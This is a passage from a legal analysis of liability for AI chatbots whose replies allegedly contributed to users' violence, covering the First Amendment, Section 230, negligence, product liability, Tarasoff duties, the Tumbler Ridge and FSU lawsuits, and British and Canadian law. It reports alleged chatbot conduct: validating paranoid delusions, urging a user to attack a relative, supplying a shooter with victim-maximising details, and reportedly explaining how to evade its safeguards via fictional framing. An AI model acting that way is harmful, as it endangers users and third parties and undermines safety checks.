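Garcia's lawyers had wanted a broader ruling. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that they argued output is not speech unless a human intended to communicate a message. The parties also disagreed about a 1983 appeals court decision on Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges joked that Blackie could "clearly speak for himself". Conway cited that decision in a footnote saying that a chatbot is not a person. Goldman objects that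 nobody had claimed it was. He thinks words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked *who* was speaking. The company had made that question harder by relying on its users' rights, which let it avoid saying who had written the words.

Barthold thinks other courts have since turned Barrett's hypothetical question into a rule, and names a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court that relied on her opinion in 2025, both in cases about social media. The Florida State University litigation raises the issue again for a chatbot, this time over the killing of other people. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

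### Section 230 and text that a model composes

A developer may also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. FIRE traces the section's reach to a 1997 appeals court ruling in favour of America Online, which read it as granting immunity even when the service knows about the unlawful content. Hundreds of courts adopted that reasoning. Section 230 would therefore probably protect the operator of the forum in Case B from a civil suit, even if someone had complained about the post. It would not protect the user who wrote the post, and it does not block federal criminal charges.

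A chatbot's reply is different because Section 230 covers only content from another provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. When a model composes a new sentence, its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for it. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that material written by AI, such as poems and polemics, would not be protected. The Court decided the case on other grounds and did not resolve the question.

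Developers can answer that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to what the user types. That argument is strongest in Case D if the chatbot only quoted a public website, and weaker if it put the facts into its own words. It is weak in Case C because, although the user may have supplied the suspicion, the chatbot added that the relative was plotting to kill him and that he must act tonight.

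Claiming a chatbot's output as its own speech can also weaken a developer's defense under Section 230. FIRE calls a language model "the product and transmitter of its developer's expression", which supports a First Amendment defense but makes it hard to argue under Section 230 that the words came from somebody else. In 2024 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok, after a child died copying a video that the app had recommended. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block the claim. A developer that relies only on its users' right to listen avoids this conflict.

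### Substitutes for the missing intent

No employee of the developer chose the words in Case C, so lawyers and scholars have looked for a substitute for intent.

One candidate for the relevant mental state is the developer's knowledge of a pattern of violence among users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and each has a one-in-50-million chance per year of attacking someone after the chatbot confirms a delusion. The developer should expect about ten attacks a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. That looks like knowledge in the strict sense, because the developer is practically certain that violence will follow. But a carmaker is just as certain that people will die in its cars, and nobody infers from this that it intends to kill them.

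More specific knowledge is better evidence. A company may know about a particular user, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, or about a particular fault, such as a model's tendency to agree with users who think their families are poisoning them. In *Garcia*, Conway let a claim against Google proceed on allegations that its own research had revealed dangers in the technology behind Character.AI. She reasoned that the allegations, if true, could show that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman replies that the concerns dated from 2021 and that either company may have fixed the problem since. In Case C, leaving a known fault of this kind in place could be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for incitement. In Case D, the answers reveal no such fault.

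Plaintiffs often focus on design choices such as flattery and persistence. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. It accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. This theory is attractive because people at the company made the design decisions. But a company that makes its chatbot agreeable to keep customers doesn't intend for anyone to be killed, just as a bar that trains its staff to keep pouring doesn't intend a crash, even if it is careless about drunk drivers.

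Design claims also raise the First Amendment problem again. Goldman argues that design is part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strong when the alleged defect is flattery, because flattery is something the chatbot says. It is much weaker when the alleged defect is a missing alert, which the company could add without changing what the chatbot says. A plaintiff in Case C could allege both defects, but in Case D the chatbot neither flattered the attacker nor pressed him to continue.

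In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding AI programs to objective standards instead of looking for intent. In practice, this means holding the companies behind the programs to those standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the company took reasonable care to reduce the risk. Like Uthmeier, Ayres and Balkin worry that a company could escape liability by automating a job. The developer in Case C would probably fail an objective standard if the user's earlier messages had made his delusion obvious, while the developer in Case D would pass.

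The Supreme Court, however, has rejected a purely objective standard for threats and requires a still more culpable state of mind for incitement. Ayres and Balkin's supporters could answer that the Court was worried about people who keep quiet for fear of being misunderstood, and that software has no such fear. But the software's developer does. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites, the Court would not let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books. A developer in that position might make its chatbot refuse to discuss poison with a novelist, or paranoia with someone worried about her brother.

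That leaves the user's intent, which may be the easiest to prove but is the least useful. It works for Jones, who used the chatbot as a writing tool. When the user is the attacker, his intent helps convict him but does not show what the developer intended. The user in Case C may not even have intended a crime, if he thought he was defending himself.

The intent a user reveals can still show what a careful reader of the conversation would have understood. According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, the widow's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave the gunman information on how many victims it takes to attract national media attention. OpenAI replied that the information was publicly available, which bears on how much the answers helped him but does not explain why a question on that subject raised no alarm. If the allegation is true, the conversation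 was not like Case D.

| Proposed substitute | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a pattern | Could show recklessness if the developer knew of this fault | No fault to know about |
| Design choices | Could show negligence, but not an intent to cause violence | No relevant design choice |
| Objective standard | Probably breached if the delusion was obvious | Not breached |
| User's own intent | Possibly none, if he thought he was defending himself | Clear, but only the user's |

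None of these gives the developer in Case C the intent that incitement requires, so the outcome depends largely on how courts classify the chatbot's reply. If they protect it as fully as a pamphlet, a family that sues over the words will probably lose, and its best chance is to claim that a safeguard was missing. If they give it the weaker protection that Salib describes, a court could apply an objective standard and let a jury decide whether the developer was negligent. The classification hardly matters in Case D, because the answers encouraged nothing and nobody had reason to be alarmed, so the developer was not at fault.

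## Judging civil claims against speakers and AI developers

Victims can win a negligence claim without proving that anyone wanted violence, but they must prove all five of its elements: a duty of care, a careless breach of that duty, factual cause, legal cause, and damage of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose an attacker firebombs an AI company's office and burns a security guard, who then sues the author of an essay that the attacker had read. The guard can easily prove damage with his hospital bills, but the rest of his case is hard. The author had no relationship with the guard or the attacker, so a judge may find that the author had no duty to protect the guard. If there was a duty, the guard has to say what a careful author would have done differently, and few judges would accept that a careful author would have kept quiet about a danger to the public. The attacker had probably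 read many similar essays, so it is difficult to show that this one was a factual cause. The author will also argue that the firebombing was a superseding cause. Even if the guard succeeds on every point, the First Amendment may still defeat his claim.

Judges have usually ended such suits on duty or on the First Amendment, often before a jury heard any evidence.

### The broadcaster that lost and the media companies that won

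In July 1970 a Los Angeles radio station owned by RKO General ran a contest in which a disc jockey drove around the city while the station announced where he was going. The first listener to find him could win cash. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for his family.

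RKO had argued that it had no special relationship with Weirum or the teenagers. The court replied that such a relationship is required only when a defendant merely failed to prevent harm, whereas RKO had created the danger by encouraging listeners to race each other. The court also rejected RKO's First Amendment defence, saying the amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

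Later courts did not read *Weirum* as making publishers liable whenever a dangerous reader reacts in a foreseeable way. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a nine-year-old girl sued over an assault by other children who, she alleged, had copied a scene from a television film broadcast a few days earlier. A California appeals court ruled for NBC because she did not claim that the film amounted to incitement. The court said *Weirum* was different because RKO had urged its listeners to do something dangerous, while the film had not urged anyone to do anything. The judges also worried that broadcasters facing negligence suits would stop showing controversial material.

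*Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old who died trying a dangerous sexual practice that a magazine had described in detail. A jury awarded damages, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award because the article, which repeatedly told readers not to try the practice, had not incited him. The case is a weaker guide to violence against others, since the boy harmed only himself, but it shows that describing something dangerous vividly does not by itself amount to encouraging it.

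*James v. Meow Media* (2002) is the closest of these cases to a modern chatbot suit. After a 14-year-old killed three students at a Kentucky high school, the victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit rejected their claims, finding that the companies owed no duty because his reaction was too unusual for them to foresee. Even if they had owed one, the court added, his decision to shoot would have been a superseding cause. It also refused to treat the ideas and images in the games as "products".

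On this baseline, someone who publishes a warning about AI has a much stronger defense than RKO had. RKO told its listeners what to do and where to go, and paid the winner, while a reader who responds to an essay with a firebomb has to think of the crime himself. That difference remains even if, as a critic could argue, a writer who says everyone will die unless AI development stops has also started a race against time.

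These cases offer a chatbot developer a weaker defense. The companies in *James* knew nothing about the boy, and their games were the same for every player. A chatbot replies to one user, often after that user has described his fears or plans, so violence may be much easier to foresee. When a chatbot urges a particular person to act at once, its conduct is closer to RKO's than to NBC's.

### Suing an advocacy group after an attack

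After an attack, victims may sue a campaign group because it has more money than the attacker. *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* limits what they can recover. Mississippi's courts had ordered boycott organisers to pay about $1.25 million for all the business the shops had lost over seven years. The US Supreme Court held that the shop owners could recover only the losses that unlawful conduct had caused. It also held that belonging to a group does not make someone liable for other members' violence unless the group has unlawful goals and that person specifically intends to further them.

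If OpenAI sued PauseAI over the April 2026 attack, it could recover at most the losses caused by the violence, such as the damage to its doors, and not the value of contracts it lost because PauseAI had peacefully persuaded customers to leave. It would also have to connect the group to the attack, and 34 messages on a public chat server would not be enough. *Claiborne* allows liability if a leader authorised, directed or ratified a specific violent act. A group that publicly approved of an attack afterwards and used it as a threat would therefore take a legal risk that PauseAI, which condemned the violence, did not take.

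*Doe v. Mckesson* tested whether a plaintiff could get around these limits by suing for ordinary negligence. In July 2016, the activist DeRay Mckesson allegedly led protesters onto a road outside police headquarters in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Someone in the crowd threw a rock or similar object and badly injured an officer. The officer argued that Mckesson should have known that blocking the road would lead to a violent confrontation with police. He did not claim that Mckesson had thrown the object or told anyone to throw it.

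The Fifth Circuit allowed the officer's claim against Mckesson in 2019. The US Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2020 so that Louisiana's highest court could first decide whether state law recognised such a duty, and in 2022 the Louisiana court answered that it could. The Fifth Circuit revived the claim in June 2023, over a dissent. Later that month the Supreme Court said in *Counterman* that incitement requires intent. When the Court declined to hear Mckesson's appeal in 2024, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it was expressing no view on the merits and pointed the lower courts to *Counterman*. A district judge ruled for Mckesson without a trial that July, and the officer appealed.

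When the only wrong is speech, the Fifth Circuit's theory is hard to reconcile with *Counterman*. Even if the theory survives, it covers only an organiser who personally directs an unlawful protest. Stop AI should take it seriously, because if its leaders blocked the entrance to a data centre and a protester injured a guard, the guard could make the same argument as the officer. The theory would not help someone whose attacker had acted alone, months after posting in the group's forum.

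### Whether a chatbot is a product

Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability law. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, so plaintiffs do not have to prove what any employee knew. California has also allowed bystanders to sue since 1969, so the family of a murdered woman could bring a claim even if she had never used a chatbot.

Plaintiffs can prove a **design defect** in two ways under California law. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. **Failure to warn** is a separate defect that depends on whether the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science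 available at the time.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, makes both kinds of claim against OpenAI. It says reasonable consumers would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The estate blames ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users and a memory feature that let the delusions build up across conversations.

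The design claim is stronger than the failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI could have made ChatGPT less agreeable or stopped it from carrying a delusion into the next conversation. A warning would have helped less, because Soelberg might have ignored it or taken it as proof of the conspiracy, and his mother would never have seen it.

Developers object that a chatbot provides a service or expresses ideas, and that strict liability covers neither. Their best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass because pilots use them as tools.

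Plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot is mass-produced software that people use as a tool. In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway accepted part of that argument, allowing product claims about defects in the Character.AI app but not about the ideas expressed in it. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that Conway also found enough at an early stage of the case to support a duty of care, and allowed a product claim against Google as a component maker.

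Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check or a memory feature, but much harder to apply to flattery, where the supposed defect is the words themselves. Judges could reasonably disagree about how to classify Case C.

Plaintiffs who succeed with a product liability theory may also avoid the superseding-cause defence, as in the California windshield case. A user who kills because a chatbot has confirmed his delusion was the first person harmed by the defect, not someone who exploited it.

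### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Some families argue that the developer should have told the police about the user, whatever the chatbot said. The general rule, however, is that nobody has a legal duty to protect one person from another. The main exception for threats comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

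The California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient can create a duty to the patient's intended victim. A therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect that victim, for example by giving a warning or calling the police.

The rule's limits matter a great deal for chatbots. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because the threat was not against an identifiable person. California later passed a law under which psychotherapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable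 victim.

#### The plaintiffs' case over Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are the main test of whether these principles apply to a developer. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI banned in June 2025, considered the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Survivors go further, claiming that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

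In a filing of October 29, 2026, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on the psychotherapist rule to argue that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It also contrasted its position with that of a therapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

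The point about licensing is weaker than it sounds because *Tarasoff* relied on a special relationship, and California courts have since found such relationships in other settings, including between colleges and their students. A company that lets people confide in its chatbot for months may still owe them or others some duty, even though the chatbot has no licence. OpenAI's point about an identifiable victim is much stronger. The public evidence doesn't show that Van Rootselaar named a victim or the school in the conversations that the employees reviewed. If she did not, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle even if one accepts the comparison with a therapist.

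Plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by setting up a system to review threats. The law sometimes holds people to a voluntary promise of protection, usually because someone relied on it or because their carelessness made matters worse. But people in Tumbler Ridge did not know about the review, so they could not have relied on it. Liability on this ground would also give other companies a reason not to review threats.

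If a court finds a duty, the employees' recommendation would be good evidence of breach, because it suggests that trained people with the same facts thought a report was needed. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because careful people could disagree about whether the account met OpenAI's threshold.

Factual causation may be the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to prove. They have to show that a call to police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. News of the violent conversations might have led officers to act differently, or it might only have added to the warnings they already had. OpenAI says much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The company names police officers, mental health providers and school officials among the people whose evidence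 matters.

#### The claim that ChatGPT added to the danger

The plaintiffs' second theory, that ChatGPT made the danger worse, doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*. Van Rootselaar opened another account after the ban and kept using the chatbot. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Mother Jones also reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute". If the full logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it merely failed to rescue people from someone else.

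OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It denies that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says that Van Rootselaar complained about the new versions, said she would switch to another AI model and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. That drop would weaken the claim that ChatGPT was still driving her towards violence in February. But a person can keep a plan after the conversations that helped form it have ended, so the dates and contents of the earlier messages matter more than her overall use.

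### The cost of reporting more users

A general rule for reporting chatbot users to police has to be judged by its effect on everyone it covers, even though almost any report looks worth making after a shooting. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. A detection system catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. If the developer reports everyone the system flags, police will receive reports on about 100,000 harmless people along with the 99, so roughly one report in a thousand will concern a real plan.

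Police can't investigate 100,000 people properly, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Those flagged would include novelists and people with intrusive violent thoughts. Some users would stop confiding in chatbots, including a few whom a good answer might have calmed. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made the same objection about therapy, predicting that a duty to warn would discourage patients from seeking treatment and lead to more violence.

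This is a strong argument against reporting every automatic flag. It is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where human reviewers had read the conversations and some wanted to call police. A duty limited to threats that a trained person has reviewed and found credible would produce far fewer false alarms, but it would still leave the company with a lot of discretion over private conversations. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) warns that users cannot assert the same privacy interest in those records, and that the company can choose to disclose them.

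In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that it had since relaxed its criteria for referring users to police. It said that reviewers could now report a possible imminent risk even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company has also pledged to get better at detecting banned users who return (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

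OpenAI began rolling out a separate feature, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. In the announcement, which Rinkerman quotes, OpenAI says adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom it may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Users must opt in, and the feature is meant for self-harm, so it would not necessarily have alerted anyone to a planned attack on others.

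Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them. Families may see OpenAI's new rules as an admission that the old ones were careless, but they generally could not use them in federal court to prove that. They could still use the changes as evidence that a different policy was feasible, if OpenAI disputed that. Altman acknowledged a mistake when he wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, but his letter does not establish a legal duty.

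### Where the lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether a chatbot developer is liable for a user's violence against someone else. Judges had ruled on where cases should proceed, whether one case should wait for another, and what the public may read. Headlines often make such rulings sound like victories on the merits.

| Lawsuit | Claim | Latest reported step |
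|---|---|---|
| Joshi (Florida State University) | Negligence over the killing of her husband | OpenAI asked for dismissal and she opposed it |
| Gourley (Florida State University) | A survivor says ChatGPT helped plan the attack | Filed in August 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge, 41 suits | Negligence, and aiding and abetting in the victims' suits | OpenAI's motion to dismiss on the merits is pending |
| First County Bank | Killing of Suzanne Adams | In coordinated proceedings in California state court |
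| *Lyons* | Suicide of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | Federal judge refused to halt the case |
| Gavalas | Suicide allegedly encouraged by Google's Gemini | Filed in federal court in California in March 2026 |

#### Florida State University

Vandana Joshi sued in May 2026 over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba. She brought negligence claims against OpenAI, and battery and wrongful death claims against the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. She argues that OpenAI should have foreseen what "the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to, as quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Her case against OpenAI therefore depends on the full sequence of his questions to ChatGPT.

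OpenAI's reply combines two steps of the negligence claim. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reports. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

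Florida's own civil suit is about consumer protection, so the state does not have to prove that the defendants owed the victims a duty. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling determines which court will hear the claims, not whether they are sound.

#### Tumbler Ridge

In September 2026, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for 30 new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

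OpenAI first asked the California court to send the cases to Canada. It argued that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, schools, mental health treatment and firearms rules, and that this local interest "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. McIntyre adds that the plaintiffs fear British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little compensation beyond funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore determine how much a claim is worth, even if OpenAI was negligent.

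OpenAI filed its motion on the merits later, on Wednesday, November 18, according to McIntyre's November 19 article. Bot Mutiny dates the filing to December 7, which is wrong because McIntyre had already described the motion by then. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that a version with fewer redactions became public on December 7. In the motion, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn and argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

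On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted chats secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of operational guidance on weapons and explosives and of references to third parties.

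According to Bot Mutiny, Corley's order covers complaints and legal briefs that quote the chats. The plaintiffs were to file these documents publicly on December 8. The complete logs await a further motion on sealing, though some headlines suggested that she had released every conversation. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a "central issue" in the cases when explaining why the public should see them, but she did not find that the responses were negligent. OpenAI is separately challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

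#### First County Bank, Lyons and Gavalas

Two lawsuits concern the deaths in Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, is suing in California state court over her killing. *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* is a federal case over her son's suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case.

Seeborg refused to pause the federal case on April 13, 2026. He had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it. One of his reasons, which is useful for later cases, was that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the defendant knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could contribute to self-harm without knowing that it could contribute to violence against others, or the reverse. Daily Journal also reports that he criticized OpenAI for repeatedly misstating the law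 on pausing federal cases. None of this means he thought the estate would win.

Gavalas is also mainly a suicide case. The armed trip that his father describes makes the claim relevant to violence against others, but nobody was hurt on it, so the harm at issue is Gavalas's own death. A win for his father would not necessarily help a stranger attacked by a chatbot user, because courts may treat a company's duty to its customers as stronger than its duty to everyone else.

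### Civil liability in the four cases

The writer in Case A should win at the first step. The essay calls for states to enforce a ban and does not invite readers to do anything dangerous, so *Olivia N.* and *James* are much closer precedents than *Weirum*. An advocacy group that republished the essay would be in the same position.

A suit against the forum user in Case B would probably fail too. The user approved of killing, so a judge might be more willing to find carelessness than in Case A. But the post is probably protected because it isn't incitement, and the victim would need evidence that the attacker saw the post and would not have acted without it.

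Case C presents the strongest claim. The chatbot told one man to act that night against a relative it had accused of plotting to kill him, so it helped create the danger, as RKO did. The relative was also easy to identify, which removes the obstacle in *Thompson*, although a failure-to-warn claim would still be weak if no employee had seen the conversation. A design claim avoids that problem. The family would have to prove that the man had not already decided to kill, and the chat log could help them do so. If the court does not give the reply full First Amendment protection, the developer will probably be liable, because violence was a foreseeable result of saying this to a delusional man.

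The developer in Case D should not be liable. Giving neutral answers to someone who has shown no violent purpose does not breach a duty, and such answers are not a product defect. If the attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere in a minute, the answers were probably not a factual cause either. Joshi's case may be different. According to PBS, state authorities say that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about the time and place that would put the most people at risk. If his questions made a violent purpose clear, OpenAI could not defend the answers simply by showing that they were accurate.

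## Applying the tests used in Britain, Canada, Europe and international law

American law protects speech about violence more strongly than the laws of most other democracies do. Under *Brandenburg*, a speaker may advocate a crime that is not imminent. Britain, Canada and the European Union have no equivalent rule, and an essay or forum post about AI can have readers in all three.

### Britain's offence of encouraging terrorism

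Section 1 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging members of the public to commit terrorism. The publisher must intend to encourage them or be reckless about whether the statement will do so, but prosecutors don't have to show that it encouraged anyone or that an attack was imminent. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

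Glorifying terrorism counts as indirect encouragement if members of the public could reasonably be expected to infer that they should copy it "in existing circumstances". Calling Moreno-Gama a hero and adding that there are plenty of other AI executives would probably meet this test. A historian's admiration for the French Resistance would not, because readers wouldn't take it to mean that they should blow up trains today.

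Recklessness is enough for the offence, but only if a reasonable person would understand the book as encouragement. An author therefore doesn't commit it just by knowing that a frightening book could push some reader to violence. Until 2019, the test was how some or all of the actual audience would be likely to understand the words, which left room for arguments based on unusual readers. Parliament's amendment makes it much harder to argue that a call for a treaty encourages violence because one unstable man took it that way.

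Human Rights Watch objects that the offence is too vague for people to know what they may say, that allowing convictions for recklessness makes this worse, and that prosecutors need not prove the speech actually encouraged anyone. The 2019 amendment somewhat weakens the first objection but does not affect the other two.

The encouraged act must also be terrorism. A government circular, *The Terrorism Act 2006*, lists serious violence, serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system among the qualifying acts, so sabotaging a data centre could qualify. The attacker must be trying to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and usually to influence a government or intimidate the public or part of it. Killing AI executives to frighten their colleagues into stopping work would very likely be terrorism, but a man killing his mother because he thinks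 she is poisoning him would not be.

### Jonathan Hall on chatbots

Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law from 2019 until November 2026. In early 2024 he called for new laws against chatbots that could radicalise users, arguing that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*). He was more cautious in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). There he called radicalisation by chatbots the hardest legal problem that AI poses for terrorism law, but saw little evidence that new laws were needed to deal with an existing problem.

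Hall calls a private conversation between one user and a chatbot a "closed loop". Nobody commits an encouragement offence in such a conversation, however violent it becomes, because the chatbot is not a person and no statement reaches anyone else. If a chatbot posts on a public platform, its words may reach the public, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the person who prompted it could predict what it would write.

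Hall thinks the developer is also unlikely to be guilty, because he doubts that someone who trains a model is the publisher of what it later writes. He concludes that even a chatbot built to radicalise lonely people in private would fall outside these offences. He knew of no such chatbot, and the nearest case he found was that of Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder.

British law is stricter about practical help. According to Hall, a developer who builds a model to help terrorists plan attacks commits several offences, but a developer normally commits none if a terrorist misuses their general-purpose model.

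Hall considered an offence of making or supplying AI intending it to generate encouragement of terrorism, but decided it would be too broad. English law can treat a virtually certain result as an intended one, and the maker of a popular model, like the maker of a word processor, may be virtually certain that one of its millions of users will use it to produce terrorist content. The offence could also catch a satirist experimenting with a chatbot. Hall preferred an offence limited to programs specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. That offence would not cover a chatbot that reinforces a family delusion.

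He also warned that extending section 1 to private messages would have "far-reaching and not necessarily desirable consequences". The government later commissioned him to review the section. In a June 2026 request for evidence, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2026) described the exclusion of private communications as the "main blocker" to using section 1 online, and asked what would follow from criminalising one-to-one encouragement. That change could affect people who groom attackers by direct message, but it would not by itself cover a chatbot, because there would still be no human speaker.

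### Canada's offence of counselling a crime

Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to counsel someone to commit a crime, even if the crime never happens. Counselling includes soliciting and inciting, and the offence covers ordinary murder as well as terrorism.

The leading case on the mental state is *R. v. Hamilton*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2005. Hamilton had emailed more than 300 people an offer of "Top Secret" files, which included bomb recipes, advice on burglary and a generator of credit card numbers. He testified that he had not read the files. The trial judge acquitted him of counselling the crimes they described, finding that he only wanted to make money.

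The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that prosecutors don't always have to prove that the accused wanted the crime to happen. They can instead prove that he deliberately encouraged it while aware of an unjustified risk that someone was likely to commit it as a result. The majority ordered a new trial on the fraud charge because Hamilton knew that using the numbers was illegal, and his motive of making money did not rule out intent. It upheld the acquittals on the explosives and burglary charges. The dissenters would have required proof of intent.

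In the earlier example, an author's million readers create a 63% chance of at least one attack. An author who knew that figure might be aware of the kind of risk that *Hamilton* describes, and Canada has no imminence rule to prevent a conviction. The author would still not be guilty, because a warning about AI does not actively encourage anyone to commit a crime, and awareness of a risk is not enough without that encouragement.

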